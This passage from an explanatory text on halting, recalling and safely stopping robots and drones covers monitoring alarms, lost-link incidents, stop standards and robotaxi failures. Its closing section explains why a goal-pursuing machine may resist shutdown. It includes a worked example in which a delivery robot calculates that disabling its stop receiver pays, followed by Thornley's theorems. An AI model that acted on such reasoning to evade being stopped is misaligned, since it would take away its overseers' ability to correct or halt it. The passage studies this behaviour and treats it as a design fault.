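Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, about 4.5%, are correct, because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to a group almost a thousand times larger than the one the alarm is meant to detect. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

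A monitor's alerts are less likely to be right when the fault it watches for is rare. The monitor that Karnik and colleagues built for the driving model caught 86.4% of the faulty reasoning passages and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the sound ones. Nearly a quarter of all passages were faulty, so about 73% of its alerts were right. With the same error rates, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right if the fault occurred once in 1,000 passages.

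A second source of evidence can make alerts much more reliable. The operator can look through the robot's camera, request its current plan or send a harmless order and see whether it responds. If this check has the same error rates as the alarm and its errors are independent of the alarm's, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true alerts and only 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so 69% of the confirmed alerts will be right. The improvement disappears if the alarm and the check depend on the same faulty sensor.

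Some robots can do harm before anyone finishes checking an alert. If the alert is right with probability p, and a misbehaving robot would do expected harm H during the check, waiting does p × H harm on average. Stopping the robot at once is better when this exceeds the loss from stopping it. When p is 4.5%, H has to be more than about 22 times that loss. A patrol robot ten metres from a road can reach it in under seven seconds, while halting it might lose a minute of patrol. Hitting a cyclist is far worse than losing 22 minutes of patrol, so the robot should halt automatically, even though about 21 of every 22 halts will be unnecessary.

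A robot is easiest to stop before it has moved. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) ran the model Astra on a small robot arm and gave it harmful instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. Astra attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover showed Astra the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times, and it accepted all 15 harmless alternatives. A control program could ask the same question before the first movement and halt the robot if the model declines. But with so few trials, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%, and Grover did not test the question in a running control loop.

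Automatic stopping is harder to justify when stopping is itself dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors over a crowd will fall on someone, and a robotaxi that brakes to a halt in a fast lane may cause a crash. With 21 of every 22 alerts false, stopping automatically could injure more people than the misbehaviour would. In these cases a milder automatic response is better, such as slowing down or holding position where that is safe, while a person checks.

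## Calling a robot back

After checking an alarm, an operator may want the robot home instead of halted where it is, because a drone over a lake or a patrol robot on a road is in a bad place to stop. Recall means calling a robot back to a chosen place, which it must travel to by itself. (A safety recall is something else, a manufacturer's formal correction of a defect in products already in use.)

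Recalling a robot is harder than stopping it. To stop the patrol robot, an order has to arrive and something has to cut the current to the motors. To come back, the robot must receive an order or have a rule to return when it loses contact. It also needs a good estimate of its position, an open route and enough charge to drive it. If each of these four conditions holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold only 81% of the time. The return also depends on the planner, which may have caused the robot to leave the yard.

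A recall can fail even over a short distance. The Associated Press article *Army Faults Soldiers' Actions After Colorado Springs Drone Crash* describes a small RQ-11 Raven that malfunctioned and flew away when soldiers at Fort Carson tried to bring it back and land it. It hit a tree outside a house 12 miles from the post. Army investigators suspected the battery or the computer but could not determine which.

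### When the command link falls silent

A robot can only infer that its operator is out of range from how long it has gone without a message. The operator's console therefore sends a heartbeat, a short signal repeated at a fixed interval, such as once a second, even when the operator has no new order. Each heartbeat resets a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot's software marks the link as lost and starts a response that the operator chose in advance.

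A short timeout causes false alarms. Suppose a robot expects one heartbeat per second and one in ten goes missing at random. If the robot reacts to three misses in a row, it will declare a lost link about every 18 minutes, although the link is working. If it waits for five misses, that happens about once every 31 hours. Real losses come in clusters, for example when a robot passes behind a building, so the timeout usually has to be longer than this calculation suggests. But a drone flying at 30 m/s covers 450 metres during a 15-second timeout.

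*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, an undated set of instructions for crews of the Shadow surveillance drone, requires the crew to load a plan for a lost link before launch. After 15 seconds without the link, the aircraft flies straight to a holding point and circles there, no higher than 2,000 feet above the ground. If the link has not returned after an hour, the aircraft shuts down its engine and opens a parachute.

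A heartbeat tests only the path from the console to the robot. If the telemetry fails, the operator can't see what the robot is doing, but the robot still receives heartbeats and carries on. Crews can then switch off their own transmitter, which makes the robot start its lost-link response. A frozen console could cause a similar problem if its transmitter kept sending heartbeats. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* reports that a workstation locked up before an RQ-4 crashed in August 2021. Investigators listed a pilot's failure to cut the control link promptly among the causes.

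### Return, wait, land or carry on

Most lost-link responses combine returning, waiting, landing and carrying on. The robot has to do all of these with its own equipment, so an onboard fault can disable both the link and the response. In August 2017, the crew of an MQ-1B Predator permanently lost contact with it about 90 minutes into a mission, and the aircraft crashed. The manufacturer's analysis, summarised by Air Combat Command, found that the most likely cause was the failure of the onboard primary control module.

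Returning is the obvious choice when home is within reach and the way is clear, but it becomes dangerous when the stored route is out of date. On 6 May 2017, an MQ-9A Reaper was on its final approach when another MQ-9A, transmitting at high power on the ground, interfered with its telemetry, according to Air Combat Command. About a minute later, the landing crew switched off the command signal to start the return, as emergency procedures required. According to the U.S. Department of Defense accident report, the landing crew had tried and failed to send its own emergency route after taking over the aircraft, so the Reaper followed the previous crew's route, which led away from the airfield and was too long for the remaining fuel. The aircraft crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the telemetry failed.

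A robot that loses contact can wait for it to return, which suits brief interruptions. Military drones normally circle while they wait, but this uses fuel they may need to get home. A ground robot uses less energy while waiting, but waiting is unsafe if it has stopped somewhere like a level crossing.

Landing ends the flight soonest, but it is dangerous over water, traffic or a crowd, and a drone may not be able to tell these reliably from an empty field. The link can also fail during a landing, as it did when an MQ-9 touched down in August 2023. Its lost-link software began a go-around, which means climbing away to try again. The U.S. Air Force attributed the accident to the lost signal and to the crew, who did not carry out the go-around procedure or check the throttle and pitch settings.

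Air traffic controllers may prefer a drone that loses its link to continue on its planned route. In *UAS Contingency Management*, a NASA study by Fern, Rorie and Shively, 12 retired controllers managed a simulated sector near Los Angeles with one drone among the airliners. In different runs the drone turned back one minute after losing its link, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its planned route. In another it made an emergency landing because of low oil pressure. None of these had a measurable effect on safety, efficiency or workload, compared with runs in which nothing went wrong. The controllers preferred the drone to manoeuvre as little as possible, ranking the planned route first, followed by the late return, the early return and the landing.

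The null result is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter. The study had few controllers, and they were unusually skilled. Every run included a drone, so the study couldn't show whether the drone's presence had already made the work harder. The simulated drone also followed its stored procedure every time, but Fern and colleagues note that real drones do not always do so. Incident reports describe unexpected turns and departures from assigned altitudes, and lost-link procedures varied between aircraft and missions because no standard existed.

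US regulators are still deciding what to require of drone operators. The FAA's BEYOND programme logged more than 48,000 flights beyond the pilot's line of sight in its first phase, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*, and the agency used the data to draft Part 108, a rule for such flights. The proposal would require operators to assess hazards before each flight and ensure reliable communications coverage, particularly for handling lost links, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

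### The point of no return

A robot can return only if it turns back early enough. A drone that can fly for 60 minutes and must land with six minutes in reserve has 54 usable minutes. If it flies at 15 m/s through the air with a 5 m/s tailwind on the way out, it covers the ground at 20 m/s, but the same wind slows it to 10 m/s on the way back. Each minute of outbound flight therefore takes two minutes to retrace, so the drone must turn back within 54 ÷ 3 = 18 minutes.

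In general, if E is the usable flying time, v the airspeed and w the outbound tailwind, the latest turning time is:

t = E × (v − w) ÷ 2v

A headwind on the way out counts as a negative w.

| Wind on the way out | Latest turn | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s tailwind | 18 minutes | 21.6 km |
| None | 27 minutes | 24.3 km |
| 5 m/s headwind | 36 minutes | 21.6 km |

A rule that sends the drone home after half its usable time would work in still air, but with the tailwind it would turn the drone back nine minutes too late. The reserve covers only two of those minutes. If the link fails after 25 minutes, the drone is 30 kilometres away with enough energy to fly only 21 kilometres back, so it would come down 9 kilometres short of home if it followed a return rule.

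The deadline is earlier if the drone waits before turning back. If it circles for six minutes first, using energy at its normal rate, it can get home with its reserve only if it loses the link within 16 minutes of take-off. The software needs to recalculate the deadline throughout the flight from the measured wind and remaining charge. If the drone loses the link after the deadline, it needs a nearer landing place.

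### The Fire Scout, August 2010

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. The ground crew lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). Its software was supposed to fly it back to the airfield and land it, but a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said this "did not happen as planned". Instead, the helicopter flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of Washington's restricted airspace (Phelps, *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*).

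Air defence commanders considered whether to let the helicopter run out of fuel or shoot it down. F-16 fighters were about to take off when the operators regained control, according to Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), although the admiral in charge said the military was "not close" to firing. The operators had switched to another ground control station, and once the link was working, the helicopter landed on their command. It had come no closer than 40 miles to the capital. A Navy spokesman said contact was lost for about 20 minutes, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, but Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) puts it at more than half an hour.

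The Navy attributed the failed return to a "software anomaly", grounded its Fire Scouts and developed a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and it abandoned the routine.

The Navy did not publish the code, but the patrol robot can illustrate how such an error might occur. Suppose its timer runs out and the software loads the route home. A delayed order then arrives, so the software marks the link as restored and cancels the return. If the programmer forgot to make the software restart the timer, it will never mark the link as lost again. Testing the link and the return separately would not expose the error, because it appears only when a message arrives within a particular fraction of a second.

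The reason the link failed is less clear. According to a review by the Pentagon's chief operational tester, reported by Breaking Defense (2011), more than half of the Fire Scout's flights from a Navy warship were incomplete, largely because of communications problems. The officers running the programme rejected much of that review. Whatever the exact rate, the helicopter was likely to need its lost-link software at some point.

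The Fire Scout obeyed when an order reached it, so nothing in the episode suggests that it resisted shutdown. The Register describes an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that also failed to follow its safety routine. Its operators never regained control, and a US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

### The Shadow, January 2017

On 31 January 2017, soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched a Shadow RQ-7Bv2, a 450-pound drone with a 20-foot wingspan, and lost their link to it soon after it left the catapult. A search found nothing. The Army announced that the drone had probably disintegrated on impact nearby, Army Times reported. On 9 February, a hiker found it near Evergreen, west of Denver, with a wing missing, according to CBS News' *Missing Army Drone From Arizona Found In Colorado*.

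Stars and Stripes reconstructed the flight from Civil Air Patrol radar data. The Shadow flew east into New Mexico, turned sharply north and crossed a national forest. Radar lost it near the Colorado border after five hours and ten minutes and about 400 miles. Evergreen was another 232 miles away, for a total of about 630 miles.

The aircraft's stated range of 77 miles, which made that distance seem impossible, is the reach of the ground station's radio link. The drone can stay up for nine hours. It averaged about 77 miles an hour on the radar track, and at that speed the last 232 miles would have taken three more hours, for a total of just over eight. Strong winds from the south-west may have helped. A link's range therefore does little to limit where a robot can go once the link has failed.

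A Fort Huachuca spokeswoman told KJZZ (2017) that the Army would investigate why the drone lost its connection and how it got to Colorado, but the Army does not appear to have published an answer to either question. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on unmanned systems policy, told Stars and Stripes that the drone's emergency programming may have failed and that the drone probably kept flying on its last heading. A programming failure fits the evidence better than a constant heading, because the drone made a right-angled turn in New Mexico. A wrong route in its memory or a navigation fault could explain the turn.

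Under the 15-second procedure described earlier, the Shadow would have circled for an hour and come down by parachute. Those instructions cover the RQ-7B in general, and the plan that the Fort Huachuca crew loaded is not public. According to the same instructions, the parachute works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground, so a Shadow that strays higher also loses its means of ending the flight. The Civil Air Patrol estimated that this one had to fly at 12,000 feet or more to clear the mountains.

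### Robots designed to work without a link

Some robots routinely lose contact with their operators while working. If the submarine Ran had turned back whenever it lost contact, it could never have surveyed the underside of an ice shelf. A military drone that has to fly through enemy jamming also needs to keep going. Designers program such robots to carry on when the link is lost, so nobody can call them back until it returns. If an operator cancels the task in the meantime, the robot will carry on, like the patrol robot behind the steel shed.

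Jamming makes it harder to decide what a robot should do when its radio link fails. Anyone with a jammer can end the robot's task if it is designed to return, or prevent its recall if it is designed to carry on. Better radios make both attacks more difficult, but the designer still has to choose which one the robot will be open to when the link fails.

The usual compromise is to let the robot keep working for a limited time without contact from its operator. A permit that expires unless the operator renews it has the same effect. With a ten-minute limit, a delivery drone flying at 15 m/s can travel 9 kilometres before it has to turn back. Cutting the limit to 15 seconds reduces this to 225 metres, but then a single tall building could block the signal long enough to send the drone home with its parcel.

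## Bringing a robot to a safe stop

A drone that has flown past its point of no return can't get home, and neither can a patrol robot with a jammed wheel, so the operator has to stop the robot somewhere else. Cutting the power can be dangerous, because a drone over a street would drop onto whoever is below. A stop is more usefully defined by the safe state the robot must reach, which means a robot rolling downhill with its motors off has not stopped.

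A robot in a safe state may still have an unfinished task in memory. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. On the self-driving farm carts described in Burro's *Safety Systems*, the red button applies the mechanical brakes but doesn't cancel the task, and the cart tries to resume once someone clears the stop. If the patrol robot worked this way and a guard stopped it in the open gate, it would drive on into the street as soon as someone released the button.

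### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories by what happens to the motors' power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to NFPA 79?* shows that the American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories.

| Category | While the machine slows down | Once it has stopped |
|---|---|---|
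| 0 | Power off from the start, no controlled braking | Power off |
| 1 | Power on, controlled braking | Power off |
| 2 | Power on, controlled braking | Power on |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts. If a relay in the patrol robot's motor circuit has welded shut, the controller can't slow the wheels, but a switch upstream of the relay still cuts their power. Category 1 needs the controller and motors to work while the machine brakes, and category 2 needs them to keep working for as long as it stands still. According to *Physical AI*, the 2016 edition of the standard generally requires emergency stops to use category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. It allows an exception when keeping the power on prevents a further hazard and a monitor checks that the machine stays still.

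Designers might want that exception for robots that work on slopes. Kinova's *E-Stop* warns that the wheels of MOVO, a mobile robot with arms, have no brakes, so it tends to roll if someone presses the button on a slope. The emergency stop described in ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* (2026) halts the drive motors but maintains their torque, so the robot doesn't slide. This can hold the robot on a ramp only while its battery and motor controller keep working.

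### Safe states for an arm, a car and an aircraft

The safe state for an industrial arm bolted to the floor is usually standing still with brakes holding the joints. Large arms typically have brakes that springs close when the power goes off, so even a category 0 stop ends safely. Smaller arms may not have such brakes on every joint. Mecademic's *Safety* warns that three of its arm's joints lack holding brakes and can sink slowly under gravity, which could bring a syringe needle or soldering iron down onto the operator. But the same manual points out that a person can easily push the joints back, which lowers the risk of a hand staying trapped, as it could if a brake held the arm against it.

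A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is unsafe, because the traffic behind it is still moving. Car engineers use the term minimum risk condition for the state a faulty vehicle should reach. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, give the example of a self-driving car pulling over to the roadside. To do this, the car needs enough working equipment to keep sensing and steering after the fault until it reaches the roadside.

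An aircraft has no lasting safe state in the air. A drone with four rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs down. If its motors stop 50 metres up, it falls for about three seconds and hits the ground at 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. A fixed-wing aircraft can glide without power, but it still needs somewhere to land. The safe state for both is on clear ground with the engine off, so stopping the aircraft means flying it there. A parachute like the Shadow's slows the descent but doesn't control where the aircraft lands.

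### Two-legged robots

A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls when it loses power. Its usual safe state is standing still with the balance software running. Machinery standards, however, assume that a machine without power is safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the fail-passive gap.

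The Siemens team built a work cell to find out where those standards stop applying. In a space 3 by 1.5 metres, a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the open side, detected anyone who entered. A safety computer then sent a stop order by radio, and the balance software brought the robot to a standing halt. The design also calls for the robot to stand still if the radio link fails, and it can't move again until a person confirms the restart.

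Engineers can rate most of this chain. In a comparable Siemens design without a humanoid, the parts that detect the emergency and decide to stop have an estimated rate of about six dangerous failures per billion hours. The last part of that design is a pair of power-cutting switches, which engineers can also rate. In the humanoid cell, the last part is balance software on an ordinary onboard computer, and it has no established failure rate. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no safety rating for the complete chain. They tentatively compare the stop to category 1, though as long as the power stays on, it better fits the definition of category 2.

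Working balance software still can't stop the robot from every posture. A robot that freezes in mid-stride may topple, for example. Sun, Pan and colleagues express this as a probability:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable stand within time T, with no failure on the way | it starts from state x)

The state x describes the robot's posture and movement when the stop begins. A stop fails if the robot falls, has a forbidden collision or pushes a joint past its limit. The state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. V(x) is too complicated to calculate exactly, so the team ran the stopping routine in simulation from many states and recorded whether each attempt worked. They trained a neural network to predict the result, taking extra samples near the boundary between success and failure. On the robot, the network can trigger a stop by itself when its prediction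 drops below α, before a safe stop becomes impossible. The team tested the method on a real G1, but it covers only a known task in known surroundings.

If a humanoid robot can no longer stop safely on its feet, trying to stay upright may do more harm than falling. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) gives a sprint, a sharp turn and a moment with both feet off the ground as examples. When the stop order arrives, its software decides whether to attempt a stand or switch to a controlled fall. In simulation, its stopping routine succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement that it had not trained on, and failed from about one in 28. Ordinary walking should be easier than many of these movements, but people near a robot still need protection when a stop fails.

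Current manuals rely on staff for part of a safe stop. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* tells them to hold its humanoid by the rear handle or secure its back against a chair before they remove the torque from its joints, and recommends at least two operators. For an immediate stop, the operator uses the remote controller to switch straight to zero torque. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* warns that its four-legged robot's legs do not lock when the power goes off, so the robot can still slide, roll or fall on stairs or a slippery floor.

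### The standard for balancing robots

No published standard yet covers how an industrial balancing robot must stop. ISO, the international standards organisation, is preparing one, ISO 25785-1, for robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced. It was still a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, said in a talk that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026). Franklin noted that a standard is not a law, but that customers and regulators can insist on certification. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

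The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. A robot entertaining diners would instead come under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots in personal and commercial use. A new edition of that standard was in ISO's approval phase in June.

China is working on broader rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a draft plan covering testing, safety governance and unique identifiers for individual robots. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 September.

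### Stopping distance

A robot keeps moving after someone decides to stop it. If v is its speed, t the delay before it starts to brake and a its deceleration, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a

The first term is the distance the robot covers at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance, which is the braking time, v ÷ a, multiplied by the average speed during braking, v ÷ 2. Doubling the speed doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

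| | Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| Same robot, coasting without brakes | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.2 m/s² | 1 m | 10 m | 11 m |
| Car in town | 14.5 m/s | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 14.5 m | 26 m | 41 m |
| Car on a motorway | 29 m/s | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 29 m | 105 m | 134 m |

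Cutting the power at once can produce the longest stop, because a robot without wheel brakes will coast. For such a robot, a category 1 stop is much shorter, because the motors slow the wheels before the power goes off.

The delay includes everything before braking begins, such as noticing the problem, reaching for a button and sending the order. A robot that stops only when its link is lost must first wait for the timeout. At 1.5 m/s, the patrol robot covers 7.5 metres during a five-second timeout and another 0.6 metres while braking at 2 m/s². If a road were ten metres ahead, the robot would stop just under two metres short of it. With a seven-second timeout, it would be in the road before it began to brake.

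People also keep moving while a robot stops. The wheeled robot in the first row takes 1.5 seconds to come to rest, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 metres in that time. If the person and the robot are moving towards each other, the system has to detect the person at least 4.4 metres away. A humanoid's stop is also harder to predict, because a humanoid on one leg may have to put the other foot down before it can stop.

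### Three humanoids on video

Videos of humanoids in public places have drawn attention to how their operators stop them. None of the three cases here has a published investigation.

In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV (2026) says its remote-control connection had reportedly failed and engineers appeared to struggle to power it down. The account rests on a widely shared video and names neither the manufacturer nor any engineer. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the behaviour to a technical malfunction and says the robot was not acting independently, but gives no more direct evidence than NDTV does.

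If the report is right, losing the link may have taken away the staff's usual way of stopping the robot. AgiBot's manual, for example, gives the emergency stop as a command on the remote controller, although nothing connects that company to the robot in Beijing. The robot might have thrashed because its balance software kept trying to correct a posture it could no longer correct, but this is a guess. Once the robot was on its back, cutting its power could no longer make it fall, which is the usual objection to doing so. A switch on its body that cut power to the motors could then have brought it to a safe state, provided staff could reach the switch without being hit.

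The restaurant case, from March 2026, is no better documented. PJ Media (2026), an opinion site relaying the technology site Futurism, describes a robot dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in the San Jose area of California. It smashed plates and sent chopsticks flying until three members of staff restrained it. No injuries were reported, and the cause and manufacturer were unknown. The article says the robot "lost control over itself", but a robot dancing its normal routine too close to a table could do the same damage. Either way, the staff in the video did not seem to know how to switch it off, so they grabbed it. The University of Melbourne's *Operational Health & Safety* page tells users of its robot dog never to try to restrain it physically.

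In the third video, from a demonstration in China, a humanoid kicks towards the engineer who is operating it. He avoids the first kick, but the second knocks the remote controller out of his hands. Khaama Press, citing Fox News and social media, reports that he picked it up and regained control. No one was injured, and the developers have not announced a cause. The report doesn't mention any order to stop before the kick, so it doesn't show that the robot was resisting shutdown. The robot ended with a martial arts bow, so the kick may have been part of its routine. The engineer was standing within kicking range with the controller in his hands. A second person standing further back with another stop control would have protected against both a fault and a badly placed kick.

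Satyress, a Californian company, publishes instructions for disabling its robot by force. The robot, ThreeHalves, is a four-legged rescue machine still in development that is more than six feet tall and can carry chainsaws. According to ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), the company says that brakes and pin locks immobilise the machine if a system fails, and that piercing its shared air reservoirs also stops it. Piercing a reservoir wouldn't depend on a radio or on the robot's software, but somebody would have to get close enough to do it. Satyress is not developing ThreeHalves as an autonomous robot, and some people online suspect that it is an art project.

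### The Navy's drone boats, 2025

There is better evidence for two US Navy accidents. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The boat's captain was thrown into the water but was rescued and declined medical attention.

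Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the vessel's autonomy mode. This mode required the vessel to keep 80 metres from every other object, but the vessel was still tied to the boat towing it. It sped away, slowed, accelerated again and swung from side to side. The towing boat's captain could not take control. After his boat capsized, the vessel turned back towards it, and another captain had to put his own boat in between. The developers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the vessels display their current mode prominently.

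The distance rule may explain why the vessel pulled away from the towboat, but not why it turned back, which the book says remains unclear. The vessel had received a valid order that nobody meant to send, and the person in danger had no stop control. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the vessel ignored an order to stop.

The following month, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. Reuters obtained videos showing a second drone boat hitting the stalled boat's side and vaulting over its deck while officials tried to fix a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat appeared to continue on its course. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own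 systems and the added autonomy software. The Navy declined to comment.

The stalled boat was motionless but not in a safe state, because it lay in the path of another boat that didn't avoid it.

### Wuhan and Cruise

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer's estimate of 100 or more cars. Police reported no injuries and said passengers could leave the cars safely, but the officer said some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some people stayed inside for nearly two hours.

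The police statement blamed a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news portal, says more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" routine that made them stop where they were. The column cites no official finding for this, so the explanation is plausible but not established. It also reports several rear-end collisions and says that the emergency buttons and back-seat phones did not get passengers effective help.

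Stopping in place might be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it is much riskier on a fast road, where drivers behind may not see the car in time. If a driver doing 29 m/s first sees a stationary car 100 metres ahead, the delay used for the motorway car in the table leaves 71 metres for braking. At the braking rate used in the table, the driver hits the car at nearly 60 km/h. A fault in a shared cloud service can also stop many cars at once, so a risk assessment for a single car doesn't cover the effect on the city's traffic. Waymo's robotaxis stalled and held up traffic in San Francisco during a power cut at the end of 2025.

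Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan, and most of its cars there were still parked under covers in July, according to the same column. By then, the drafters of a mandatory Chinese standard had completed a version for approval. It requires a car that loses reliable communications or remote assistance to respond reasonably using its own systems. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisations for robotaxis in China were back in force later that month, after being suspended for several months.

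A rule that always sends the car to the roadside would be dangerous too. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In November, Cruise announced a safety recall of 950 cars to correct the software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed stopped.

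## Why pursuing a goal can give a machine reason to avoid being stopped

As far as the reports show, none of the robots in the accidents described so far acted to prevent people from stopping it. But a robot with no fault and a clear order arguably could, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off.

### The argument and its sources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) wrote that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off", even though nobody programmed it to. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot that is off can't play chess, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone switch it off. He said the same pressure applies to any goal and any kind of software.

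In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general version, called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) quotes his claim that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent here is anything that selects actions to reach a goal. Staying in operation is one such aim. The best-known example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) repeats.

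In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues treated the worry as a design problem. They wanted a system that would tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), they also wanted it to avoid deceiving the programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down as it changes.

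The argument has four premises:

- The machine selects actions by their expected effect on a goal.
- A stop would lower the chance of reaching that goal.
- The machine represents the possibility of a stop, and can do something to make one less likely.
- Nothing else that the machine values outweighs what it gains by avoiding the stop.

If all four premises hold, the machine will choose an action that makes it less likely to be stopped, even if it has no fear or wish to survive.

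### A delivery robot's calculation

Suppose a delivery robot scores a completed delivery as 1 and an uncompleted one as 0. It puts the chance that someone will stop it on the way at 0.3. It could first disable its stop control, for example by switching off the receiver for stop orders, at a cost of 0.05 in time and energy. Its expected scores are:

Leave the control alone: (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.7

Disable it: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

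The planner selects the higher score, so the robot disables its stop control. In general, let p be the chance of a stop, V the value of the task and c the cost of resisting. Leaving the control alone scores (1 − p)V and disabling it scores V − c, so the robot resists when:

pV > c

The robot interferes with the stop control because it expects to lose 0.3 from being stopped and only 0.05 from interfering. If it expected a stop on only one trip in 25, leaving the control alone would score 0.96, and the robot would do that instead. Stopping the robot more often, or giving it more valuable parcels, strengthens its reason to resist.

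The score is at fault because it leaves out the instruction to stop when told, just as the patrol robot's travel-time score left out the instruction to stay inside the gate.

### Thornley's theorems

The delivery robot maximises a number. Thornley, a philosopher, proves a similar result for a wider class of agents, which only have to rank prospects. A prospect is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. The agent in his proof can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. He assumes six things about how the agent ranks prospects and chooses.

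| Assumption | What it means |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses this to evaluate its actions now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It is indifferent between futures that differ only in whether it tampered with the button |
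| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it |
| Transitivity | If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C |
| Better Chances | It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B |

According to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the pressing if it prefers what will happen with the button pressed. Because the agent is indifferent to tampering as such, its three actions differ only in how likely they make each outcome. Better Chances then implies that it will choose the action most likely to bring about the outcome it prefers.

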